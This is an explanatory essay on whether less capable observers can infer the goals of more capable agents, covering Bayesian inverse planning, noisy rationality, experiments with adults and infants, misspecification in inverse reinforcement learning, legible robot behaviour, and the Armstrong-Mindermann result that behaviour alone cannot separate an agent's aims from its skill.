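# Can weaker observers reliably infer the goals of stronger agents?

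## What inferring a goal from behaviour involves

Goal inference is reasoning from what someone does to what they are trying to achieve. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver sees a pedestrian turn toward the kerb, infers that the pedestrian means to cross, and slows down. The observer is the person or machine that tries to work out the goal, and the agent is the person or machine that has the goal.

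Inferring a goal is harder when the agent is more capable than the observer, as when a beginner watches a grandmaster, a car owner listens to a mechanic, or engineers test an AI model that writes better code than they do. The capability gap is how much better the agent is than the observer at the task in question. It makes inference harder because observers naturally infer a goal by asking "what would I do if I wanted that?", and a weak player's answer is a poor guide to what a strong player would do.

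A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a fact about the agent's internal workings or just a description that observers find useful. Daniel Dennett took something close to the second view. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer treats a thing as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to explain its behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea and shows that every system can be described this way, though the description may be trivial. Finding a goal that fits the behaviour is therefore fairly easy, and the hard part is finding one that fits better than its rivals.

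Goals also come in layers. Suppose White gives up a bishop to break up the pawns that shelter Black's king. Breaking up the pawns is a subgoal, something White pursues because it serves something else. Winning the game is the final goal, which White wants for its own sake. If the king escapes to the other side of the board, White will probably lose interest in those pawns, but not in winning. A spectator who announces "she's going after the pawns" may be quite right and still have named only the subgoal. (For a professional who needs the prize money, winning is itself a subgoal, so the label depends on where one stops asking why.)

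### Planning run backwards

Planning goes from a goal to actions. Goal inference goes the other way, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the recipe:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the probability of each goal given what the agent did, which is what the observer wants to know. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the chance that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. P(goal) is the prior, how plausible the goal was before the agent acted. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one. A goal missing from the list of candidates can never be inferred, however well it would have explained the actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, called this kind of inference "inverse planning", by analogy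 with the idea that vision is computer graphics in reverse.

The likelihood needs a theory of how agents choose. Perfect rationality is too brittle for the job, since a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. The common fix is noisy rationality, which Baker and colleagues used in the same paper:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

Here Q(action) is how good the action is for an agent with that goal, counting everything that follows from it, and β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it becomes nearly certain to pick the best action. The probabilities depend only on differences in Q, so an action whose Q is higher than another's by d is exp(β × d) times as likely.

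A small example illustrates the two formulas. A woman stands on a straight street with a café five blocks to the west and a library five blocks to the east. The observer thinks she is equally likely to be heading for either. Each block takes one unit of effort to walk. If she wants the café, her whole walk is five blocks if she first steps west and seven if she first steps east, because she has to come back. The difference is 2, so with β = 1 she steps west with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, if she wants the café, and 0.12 if she wants the library. After seeing her step west, the observer gives the café a probability of 88 per cent. A second step west multiplies the odds by the same factor and raises that probability to 98 per cent.

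With β = 0.5, the same two steps raise the café's probability to only 73 and then 88 per cent, because the observer allows for more aimless wandering. The prior also matters. If the observer had initially given the café a probability of 10 per cent, the two steps with β = 1 would raise it to 45 and then 86 per cent.

This case is easy partly because the observer can count blocks as well as the walker can, so both assign the same values to the same steps. An observer who plans less well than the agent puts the wrong values into the formula. It also helps that the two goals require steps in opposite directions. If the café and the library had both been to the west, the observer could not have told from her first step which one she was heading for. Observers should look at the places where candidate goals prescribe different actions, which *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during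 Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls "critical decision points".

Noisy rationality is a convenient assumption with known defects. If the walker has two westbound pavements instead of one, the formula treats them as separate options, and the chance that a library-goer heads west rises from 12 to 21 per cent, though nothing about her has changed. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the exponential rule is the only consistent choice, and warns against using it where actions come in near-duplicates like this. It also points out that those conditions don't determine β. Doubling all the values and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. This suggests that behaviour may not be enough to distinguish how much an agent cares from how well it chooses.

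The rule is still standard. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers and infer from those choices what people value. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers usually fix one β for all the feedback, which treats every judgment as equally careful.

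### How adults and infants do it

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in a similar way. In their first experiment, 16 volunteers watched a dot move through a simple maze toward one of three marked spots. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each spot was to be the destination. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle and others had a wall with a gap. When the gap offered a shortcut to spot B but the dot went around the wall, the volunteers rated B as less likely because the dot had not taken the shortcut. They did so right away, before the dot had turned toward any of the spots.

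In a second experiment, people made judgments in hindsight about an earlier point on the path. In a third, they saw several complete routes and predicted the next one from a new starting point. The researchers compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a crude shortcut based only on the latest step. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

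| Model | Judging along the way | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change en route | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal possible en route | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model fit very well in each experiment, but it was not always the same model. In the first experiment, the shortcut did nearly as well, falling behind mainly on a few trials where the latest steps were ambiguous but the whole path was not. The third experiment is the most informative about subgoals. Any path fits some sufficiently elaborate series of subgoals, so an observer needs a reason not to infer them everywhere. People were reluctant to infer a subgoal when an obstacle could explain a bend in the route. They inferred one when the dot made a long detour, and did so more confidently when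 it passed through the same spot from several different starting points.

These correlations measure how closely people's judgments match a model's, not whether the people were right. A correlation can be high even if the people and the model make the same mistakes. The same is true of newer work such as *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), in which people saw someone act on a set of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person intended. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.88.

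Infants make simpler inferences of the same type. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 babies an animated character that jumped a low wall to reach one companion but refused to jump a medium one. To reach another companion, it jumped the medium wall and refused only a high one. The character then chose between the two companions with no walls in the way. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. Averaged across this version and others with ramps or trenches instead of walls, they looked for 27.0 seconds when the character chose the companion it had made less effort to reach, and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. The researchers' explanation is that babies assume an agent maximises reward minus effort, and so infer that it places a higher value on a goal it works harder to reach.

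Ten-month-olds cannot jump walls, but this gap in physical ability did not impair their inference. An observer can recognise that a higher wall takes more effort without being able to jump it, and one who can rank the costs correctly has most of what the inference requires.

Even younger babies respond to whether the evidence distinguishes between possible goals. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, tested three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things. When an actor kept reaching for the same toy in the same place, the babies did not infer which of the two was the goal, and looked equally long (22.0 seconds) whether the toy or the place then changed. When the toy moved around and the actor followed it, they looked longer at a reach for a different toy. When the toys changed but the place stayed the same, they looked longer at a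 reach to a different place.

However, *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) found no sign that ten-month-olds expect a character that likes bananas to choose three bananas over one, or to choose the banana behind the lower of two walls. Babies seem better at inferring what an agent values from its choices than at predicting a new choice. This difference matters because identifying a goal is easy to confuse with predicting behaviour.

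### Putting a number on the gap

Chess has an unusually good measure of ability, the Elo rating, which players gain or lose according to their results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the score to expect for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take an agent with a rating of 2200 and an observer with 1800. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, so the agent's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), about 0.91 points per game. The official conversion table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), gives 0.92. At a gap of 800 points the formula yields 0.99.

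An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is usually higher than the chance of winning. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) uses data from 7.7 million tournament games. When White was rated about 2500 and Black about 2300, White won 69.3 per cent of games, lost 13.4 per cent and drew the rest. That averages 0.78 points per game, slightly above the formula's 0.76, as expected, since White moves first.

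### Moves, outcomes and goals

An observer who claims to understand a stronger agent might mean that they can predict its moves, predict the outcome, or name its goal. People can do any one of these without the others. Neighbours may know exactly when a woman leaves for work without knowing what she does there. A beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but cannot guess the next move.

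To do any of them reliably, an observer has to do better than chance, and their confidence has to be calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the things they call 70 per cent likely turn out to be true. The observer also has to stay accurate and calibrated as the capability gap grows. What an observer needs to achieve this differs a good deal from case to case.

Almost anyone who knows chess can predict moves better than chance, since a middlegame position may offer 30 legal moves and a random guess is right only about 3 per cent of the time. A calibrated observer would assign probabilities to several moves, and those probabilities would roughly match how often the moves were played. The more important test is whether the observer's accuracy holds steady as the agent gets stronger. For example, an observer rated 1500 could predict the moves of agents rated from 1500 to 2500. If the observer's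 hit rate falls steadily as the agent's rating rises, they were probably predicting what they would have played themselves.

Outcomes, by contrast, can get easier to forecast as the gap in strength widens. Someone who cannot follow a single move can still expect a player 1200 points stronger than their opponent to score 0.999. But that forecast comes from the ratings alone, so an observer who claims to have learned something from watching has to predict outcomes better than the ratings do, not just better than chance. Forecasts based on ratings can also be miscalibrated. Milvang found in 2015 that real results did not follow the probabilities in FIDE's handbook, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed its rating scale to bring the two back into line. The forecast also depends on the stronger player trying to win, so it would be wrong for a grandmaster who is letting a child win.

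Naming the goal is the hardest of the three to score, because somebody has to know the right answer. Chess is a poor test of this skill because the rules already tell the observer what the players want, so watching them adds nothing. A fair test needs several plausible goals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested four programs that saw part of an agent's path and had to identify its goal. The best program was right 14 per cent of the time after a tenth of the path, 36 per cent at the halfway point and 59 per cent after nine-tenths. The low early scores suggest there were many candidate goals, so 59 per cent is probably far above chance, though the program was still wrong about two times in five.

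Calibration about goals depends on an accurate model of the agent. If the walkers on the street with the café and the library are more erratic than the observer thinks, with a true β of 0.5 where the observer assumes 1, then after one step west the observer will be 88 per cent confident in its guess but right 73 per cent of the time. As for stability, the best program in the 2026 test did about as well on agents it had not met in training as on those it had, scoring 60 per cent after nine-tenths of the path. This is encouraging, but the result may not extend to stronger agents, since new agents are not necessarily stronger.

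## How an observer who plans less well misreads an agent

A weaker observer doesn't know how the agent would pursue each goal, so it assigns the wrong values to P(actions | goal). It may therefore confidently infer the wrong goal instead of being unsure which goal is right.

### Gold and silver

An agent wants either gold or silver, and an observer considers the two equally likely. The observer thinks gold is 9 steps away by the left road and 5 by the right, while silver is 4 steps away by the left road and 8 by the right. The agent goes left.

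If those distances are right, going left costs a gold-seeker four extra steps and saves a silver-seeker four. With β = 1, noisy rationality gives

P(left | gold) = 1/(1 + e⁴) = 0.018

P(left | silver) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982

so the observer is 98 per cent sure that the agent wants silver, which is odds of about 55 to 1.

But the agent knows a shortcut that the observer has missed, which puts gold only 3 steps away by the left road. The correct value of P(left | gold) is therefore 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881. An observer who saw the shortcut would give gold a probability of 0.881/(0.881 + 0.982), or 47 per cent, and would conclude that the left turn is almost no evidence either way. The two observers watched the same move and used the same formula, prior and β, so they reach different conclusions only because they disagree about the distance to gold by the left road.

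More evidence can make the error worse. If the agent goes left again on another day, the first observer multiplies the odds by 55 again and gets about 3,000 to 1 for silver. That would be sound if the distances were right, but they are wrong, so the same mistake enters the calculation on both days and repeated observations don't average it out.

Observers can limit the damage by doubting their own model. The simplest way is to lower β, which allows for an agent that often takes the longer road. With β = 0.25, one left turn makes the observer only 73 per cent sure of silver. This only slows the error, because four left turns at β = 0.25 produce the same odds of 55 to 1. A better way is to doubt the map. For example, an observer could keep β = 1 but allow a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a shortcut to gold like the one described. The table shows how sure of silver each observer becomes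 when the agent wants gold. The last column assumes 40 separate trips, of which 35 go left, because a gold-seeker who knows the shortcut would still take the right road about one time in eight.

| Observer | One left turn | Two left turns | 40 trips, 35 to the left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong map, β = 1 | 98% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| Wrong map, β = 0.25 | 73% | 88% | almost 100% |
| Wrong map, 10% chance of a shortcut | 90% | 93% | 3% |
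| Correct map | 53% | 55% | under 1% |

The result in the last column depends on the few right turns. A silver-seeker would hardly ever turn right, but a gold-seeker with a shortcut sometimes would. An observer who has ruled out the shortcut cannot use this clue properly, because on their map the 35 left turns outweigh the five right ones.

The third row overstates how much self-doubt helps, because this observer happened to suspect exactly the right shortcut. Vaguer doubts help less. If the observer instead allows a 10 per cent chance that the map is worthless and the agent's direction has nothing to do with its goal, they still end up almost certain of silver after the 40 trips.

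An observer who can follow the agent to the end of the road will see it pick up the gold and learn about both the goal and the shortcut, but this doesn't help an observer who has to act before the agent arrives.

### Observers who plan better than the agent

Most research on goal inference studies the reverse case, where the observer plans well and must allow for the agent's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that looks a limited distance ahead, carries out a partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Their program randomly draws the agent's search budget, which is the number of situations the agent considers before it moves. It keeps a pool of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends these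 plans and gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the agent's actions.

In an experiment reported in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), participants watched an agent in a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. In one animation the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck at the second. Participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. The standard noisy-rationality model instead shifted probability to the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. It assumes that the agent has worked out the whole maze in advance, and an agent that had done so would not have wasted the key trying to reach the red gem.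 Across 16 animations, a model that assumes limited planning correlated with people's judgments at 0.87.

Here the observer overestimates the agent's foresight, whereas in the gold and silver example it underestimates the agent's knowledge. In both cases, the observer is wrong about the agent's planner, the process that turns a goal into actions. The principle that P(actions | goal) should come from the agent's planner, not the observer's, therefore also applies when the observer is weaker.

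Another is the saving in computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an observer who relies on optimal plans would have to compute one for every candidate goal in advance, which is infeasible for all but the simplest problems. Their program avoids this by extending each hypothetical plan only as far as the agent has gone. A weaker observer needs that saving even more.

Learning how a particular agent usually behaves also helps. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, found that people quickly learn an agent's odd habits of movement and discount them when interpreting its actions. They judge a path against that agent's normal efficiency rather than the shortest possible route. A weaker observer could do something similar by first watching the agent on errands whose purpose is known. After seeing the agent fetch gold by the left road a few times, the observer wouldn't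 need to know where the shortcut runs to interpret that route.

A weak planner cannot simulate a strong one at will, the way a strong planner can simulate a weak one by cutting its search short. A beginner at chess cannot list what a grandmaster saw, though the grandmaster can often guess what the beginner overlooked. Extra time narrows the gap, since the observer can spend an hour on a move that took the agent a minute. It also helps that the point of a good move is easier to see once somebody has played it. But more searching will not reveal an option that is missing from the observer's model of the world.

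Newer work has the same limitation. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) built a robot that watches a person do a task one to three times and then does it in a new setting. A model that handles both images and text generates possible explanations of what the person wanted, and a planner scores how sensible the demonstration would have been under each. The robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of a robot without this kind of inference after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. The method allows for clumsy demonstrators, but its planner can plan only picking things up, moving them and putting them down, so it would presumably have trouble interpreting a person who tips a tray to empty it.

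Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, come closer to the problem by having the observer infer ability as well as goals. In their experiment, 28 people each worked with a robot on a shopping task. Only the person knew the shopping list, and both partners were unable to pick up certain items. The robot jointly estimated what the person wanted and what the person could do, so it did not have to conclude that someone who left an item alone didn't want it. Teams scored higher with this method. However, the robot could learn what people were unable to do by watching them fail, and such failures are easy to see. Superior skill is harder for a weaker observer to recognize, because a move that the observer doesn't understand looks much like a mistake, or like a good move toward some other goal.

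### The wrong picture of the task

Researchers who want a machine to infer goals usually write the goal as a reward function, which scores each state or action by how good it is for the agent. Inferring this function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method assumes the observer and the agent picture the task the same way.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an observer infers the wrong preference. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could walk through some of them, but she thinks they are all locked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who knows that some buildings are unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

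The researchers turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks, some of which had a light blue notch that a traveller could walk through. Each simulated traveller went through three mazes. In the hardest case, the traveller preferred pink but did not realise that it could walk through the notches. It could reach pink without them in only one of the three mazes, so it went to pink once and to yellow twice.

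A program that inferred only the reward function wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this traveller preferred yellow. A second program inferred both the reward and the traveller's picture of the maze, and correctly inferred a preference for pink. Of 100 people asked the same question, 70 per cent got the hardest case right, and 98 or 99 per cent got each of the other three right. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and at 0.76 with the first's, though these figures are rough because there were only four cases.

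There is also a formula for how bad the consequences can get, which Rane and colleagues take from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. Imagine two learners who watch the same agent and then do the task themselves. One allows for the agent's mistaken picture and the other doesn't. The difference between what they earn is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

where R_max is the largest reward available in a single step and D is the largest mismatch, over all situations and actions, between what an action really leads to and what the agent thinks it leads to. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, so an agent with a high γ cares more about the distant future. At γ = 0.9 the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and at γ = 0.99 it is 9,900. A given mismatch can therefore do far more harm when the task calls for planning a long way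 ahead. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

In these mazes the observer knows about the shortcut and the traveller doesn't, the reverse of the gold and silver example. The mathematics is the same either way, because it depends only on the difference between the picture the agent planned with and the one the observer assumes. But the 70 per cent figure may be poor evidence about weaker observers. The instructions told participants that notches existed and that travellers might overlook them, so they had only two possible pictures to choose between. An observer who had never noticed the notches would not know to consider both.

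### How sensitive the inference is to small errors

Every observer's model of the agent is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right goal. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and so knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what it does in each situation. They then ask whether the inferred reward function is guaranteed to be close to the true one, measuring the difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order.

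An error in β alone doesn't change which goal an observer eventually settles on, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and keeps their order the same. It does change how quickly the observer becomes confident. That is why β mattered so much in the gold and silver example, where the observer had seen only one or two trips.

Errors about what actions lead to are much more serious. If the observer is even slightly wrong about this, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one will be below 0.5. At that distance, two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

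Any error in the observer's probabilities, however small, can cause a large error about the agent's goal if the agent's rewards are extreme enough. Suppose the observer believes that a path is equally likely to lead to a meadow or a swamp. If an agent values the meadow at +100 and the swamp at −100, the observer calculates that the path is worth 0 to it on average, and so expects it to treat the path as an agent that cares about neither place would. If the true probability of reaching the meadow is 51 per cent, the path is worth +2 to this agent. If the agent instead values the two places at +10,000 and −10,000, the path is worth +200, and the observer will attribute its eagerness to take the path to some quite different reward.

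Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount rate, which is a problem because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. They also show that a tiny error about the agent's policy can be enough to mislead the observer. An agent that is almost indifferent between two outcomes behaves nearly the same way whichever it slightly prefers, so a small error in the record of its behaviour can make the observer infer the opposite preference.

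These are worst-case results, which apply when the agent might have practically any reward function, including very strange ones. Reward inference can still work when there are fewer possibilities. If the agent can only want gold or silver, an observer who thinks that gold is 8.9 steps away by the left road when it is really 9 will still get almost exactly the right probabilities. Skalse and Abate note that narrowing the list of possible rewards in this way might avoid the problem, provided that the true one stays on the list. The theorems do rule out the general argument that a roughly correct model of the agent must yield roughly the right goal.

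Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer study by the same two researchers, reviews earlier work. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors about rewards, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that being wrong about which options the agent had, the mistake in the gold and silver example, can be catastrophic. An impossibility theorem rules out learning both the agent's planner and its goals from the same behaviour unless the observer makes further assumptions.

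### What people make of the agents they watch

Few studies have asked people to watch a trained agent and describe its reward function in their own words. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) came close in *Can You See How I Learn?*. They showed nine people videos of a program learning to cross a small frozen lake full of holes, and interviewed them about what they thought was going on. One participant inferred that the program was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function contained nothing about safety. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so the program had to avoid holes to reach the exit, and the participant mistook this subgoal for a final goal. A larger study by the same team, with 34 people, cannot show how common such errors are, because the researchers told participants beforehand what the robots were supposed to achieve.

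Observers are easier to score when they choose from a list of goals. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, showed 110 adults 45-second recordings of other adults pushing simulated balls around a touchscreen. Each player was trying to find out either which of two balls was heavier or whether the two attracted or repelled each other. The observers had to say which of these the player was testing, and they were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 66 per cent of the time when the player's actions produced good evidence about the question, and 54 per cent when they did not. For two of the recordings, in which the player was comparing weights and the balls happened to attract each other, only 33 per cent of the answers were right. Presumably the observers noticed the attraction and assumed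 the player was testing for it. There was no particular capability gap between observers and players, so inferring goals can be hard even among equals with only two goals to choose from.

Most studies of trained agents test prediction instead. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), participants knew which features of a task affected a simulated robot's score, but not by how much. A delivery robot, for example, lost points for every step and for going through mud, and gained points for recharging. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations and then predicted the robot's best route in new layouts. Their predictions were entirely right for 86 per cent of the easy layouts, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. They were also less confident on the harder layouts, so they had some sense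 of when they were likely to be wrong.

It isn't clear how much of the drop to 40 per cent reflects a misunderstanding of the robot's goal. Someone who knows exactly what a step, a patch of mud and a recharge are worth can still fail to find the best route, and two people with different ideas of how bad mud is will often predict the same route. These scores therefore measure a mixture of goal inference and planning skill. The observers also had a good deal of help, because the researchers had told them which factors the robot took into account and had chosen the demonstrations to be instructive.

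### Agents that make themselves legible

Roboticists call behaviour legible when it lets an observer work out the agent's goal quickly. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes how a robot can choose its actions so that people form more accurate beliefs about what it wants. In the gold and silver example, an agent that wants gold and knows about the observer's faulty map could take the right road. This takes 5 steps instead of 3, but it makes the observer 98 per cent sure, correctly, that the agent wants gold. The agent has to know what the observer believes and want to be understood, so an agent that hides its goals would not do this.

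The delivery robot illustrates how a sequence of demonstrations can narrow down what people think its reward is. It first takes a detour of two extra steps around some mud, which shows people that going through the mud is at least as bad as two extra steps. But they may now think that it would take almost any detour to avoid mud. So it next drives straight through mud where the detour would have taken four extra steps, which shows that mud is no worse than four extra steps. The second demonstration is useful because someone who had seen only the first would not expect it. Lee and colleagues compared demonstrations chosen to be surprising in this way with ones chosen by a more standard method. The surprising ones raised accuracy on hard layouts from 37 to 44 per cent but lowered it on easy ones from 90 to 83 per cent, and made no significant difference overall.

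In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) also tried to choose instructive examples for a driving experiment. Their simulated car weighed five things, including its distance from other cars, how sharply it accelerated and how much it turned. After watching some examples, participants predicted which of four manoeuvres the car would make in each of six new traffic situations. The researchers did not ask them to state the car's priorities, on the grounds that people cannot write down a reward function.

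One well-chosen example would have been enough for a perfect reasoner, because only the car's true priorities would have produced exactly that path. Real people cannot tell a perfect path from one that is very slightly worse, and they did significantly better with examples chosen on the assumption that similar-looking paths are hard to tell apart. The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (0.03), but their variety made a large difference. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. As in the gold and silver example, seeing only one kind of evidence was worse than seeing none, since these people did worse on the cases where the car merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all.

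Participants who saw examples that the researchers had chosen to be both instructive and varied did better than those who had watched the car in random situations. The result was only just significant (p = 0.049) and would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Demonstrations work better when the teacher checks what the observer has understood. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) divided 204 people into three groups. One group only watched a robot's demonstrations, another also took short tests and saw the correct answers, and the third received further demonstrations and tests on whatever they had got wrong. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in new layouts, and the researchers measured how many points each predicted route would lose compared with the best one. The average loss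 was 0.42 for the group that only watched, 0.29 for the group with tests and 0.24 for the group with tailored teaching, 43 per cent less than for the first group. Most of the advantage came from the harder of the two tasks, where tailored teaching reduced the loss from 0.62 to 0.33. Yet the three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, so the people who had learned less apparently didn't realise it.

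## Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from skill

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even someone who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation cannot work out from that alone what the agent wants. Different goals, pursued with different kinds of skill, can produce the same behaviour. Watching an agent for longer can therefore correct only some mistakes about its goals.

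### One policy, many explanations

The argument splits the agent into a reward function R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π and has to recover both the planner p and the reward function R. This is like having to name two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten, when any first number works if the second is chosen to match. Similarly, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

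Suppose a chess player reaches two positions. In the first, she captures an undefended queen instead of retreating. In the second, she captures a pawn instead of giving checkmate. Most spectators would say she wants to win and overlooked the checkmate. The table gives three other explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The numbers in the table are the rewards she attaches to each move.

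| Planner | Capture queen | Retreat | Capture pawn | Checkmate | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Makes these two captures whatever she wants |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward |

All three predict exactly the moves she made. The greedy planner's reward function just restates her moves as preferences, so on that reading she never makes a mistake. She makes none on the indifferent reading either, because she has no preferences to violate. On the anti-greedy reading, both captures are blunders. Showing the observer more positions doesn't help, because each row can be extended to cover them.

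The opposite of the sensible explanation fits the same behaviour. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. So perhaps the player wants to lose, but her mistakes make her play exactly like someone who wants to win and sometimes misses a checkmate.

A crude method of inference can easily mistake an agent's failures for its goals. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on how to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal, gives the example of a wasp caught in a sugar-water trap. The theory that the wasp wants to be in the trap fits its behaviour better than the theory that it wants sugar. Similarly, a weak chess player who loses most games may look like someone trying to lose. The essay proposes attaching limits to the goal, such as how many positions the player can examine per move. That gives the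 sensible answer, but only because the observer has added an assumption about what the agent can and cannot do.

### What a wrong choice could cost

A mistaken goal does most harm when someone acts on it. Suppose a helper wants to serve the agent's goal but cannot tell what it is. The regret of a policy is how much less it earns than the best possible policy would:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn under R, and V(π, R) is what π earns. If every reward function is still possible, then whatever policy π the helper follows,

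max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

There is always some goal for which the helper's regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could produce for any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, who proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a robot whose reward signal might be wrong in any way. Their proof pairs each reward function with its reverse, so that a situation worth r (between 0 and 1) under one is worth 1 − r under the other. Over t steps, a policy's rewards under the two add up to exactly t, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other.

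In an example adapted from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a helper spends each of ten turns in one of two rooms. One room earns 1 point per turn and the other earns nothing, but the helper doesn't know which is which. Staying in one room risks missing out on all 10 points, while alternating guarantees 5, the most any policy can guarantee.

The bound assumes that the agent could have any goal, including the exact opposite of the one it seems to have. The result is hardly surprising under that assumption, and a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) objected that it essentially repeated Everitt and colleagues' theorem. The reviewer thought the new and important part was the claim that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help.

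### Why simplicity does not settle it

People normally dismiss strange explanations as needlessly complicated, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no explanation that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate explanations add only a few lines of code to the policy, such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 point for whatever move the policy makes", so they are among the simplest explanations available.

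Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex. A full account of someone's goals and biases has to specify how far they fall short of their own goals in each situation. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation would have to include the size of each such effect. It would also have to decide what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about across cultures and sometimes change their minds about when they hear an argument.

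The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is very long. Switching between two languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign or wrapping a policy in a planner add at most c to the length. Under that definition, they prove that the degenerate explanations are within c of the simplest. They call the result semi-formal because how small c has to be is a matter of intuition and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

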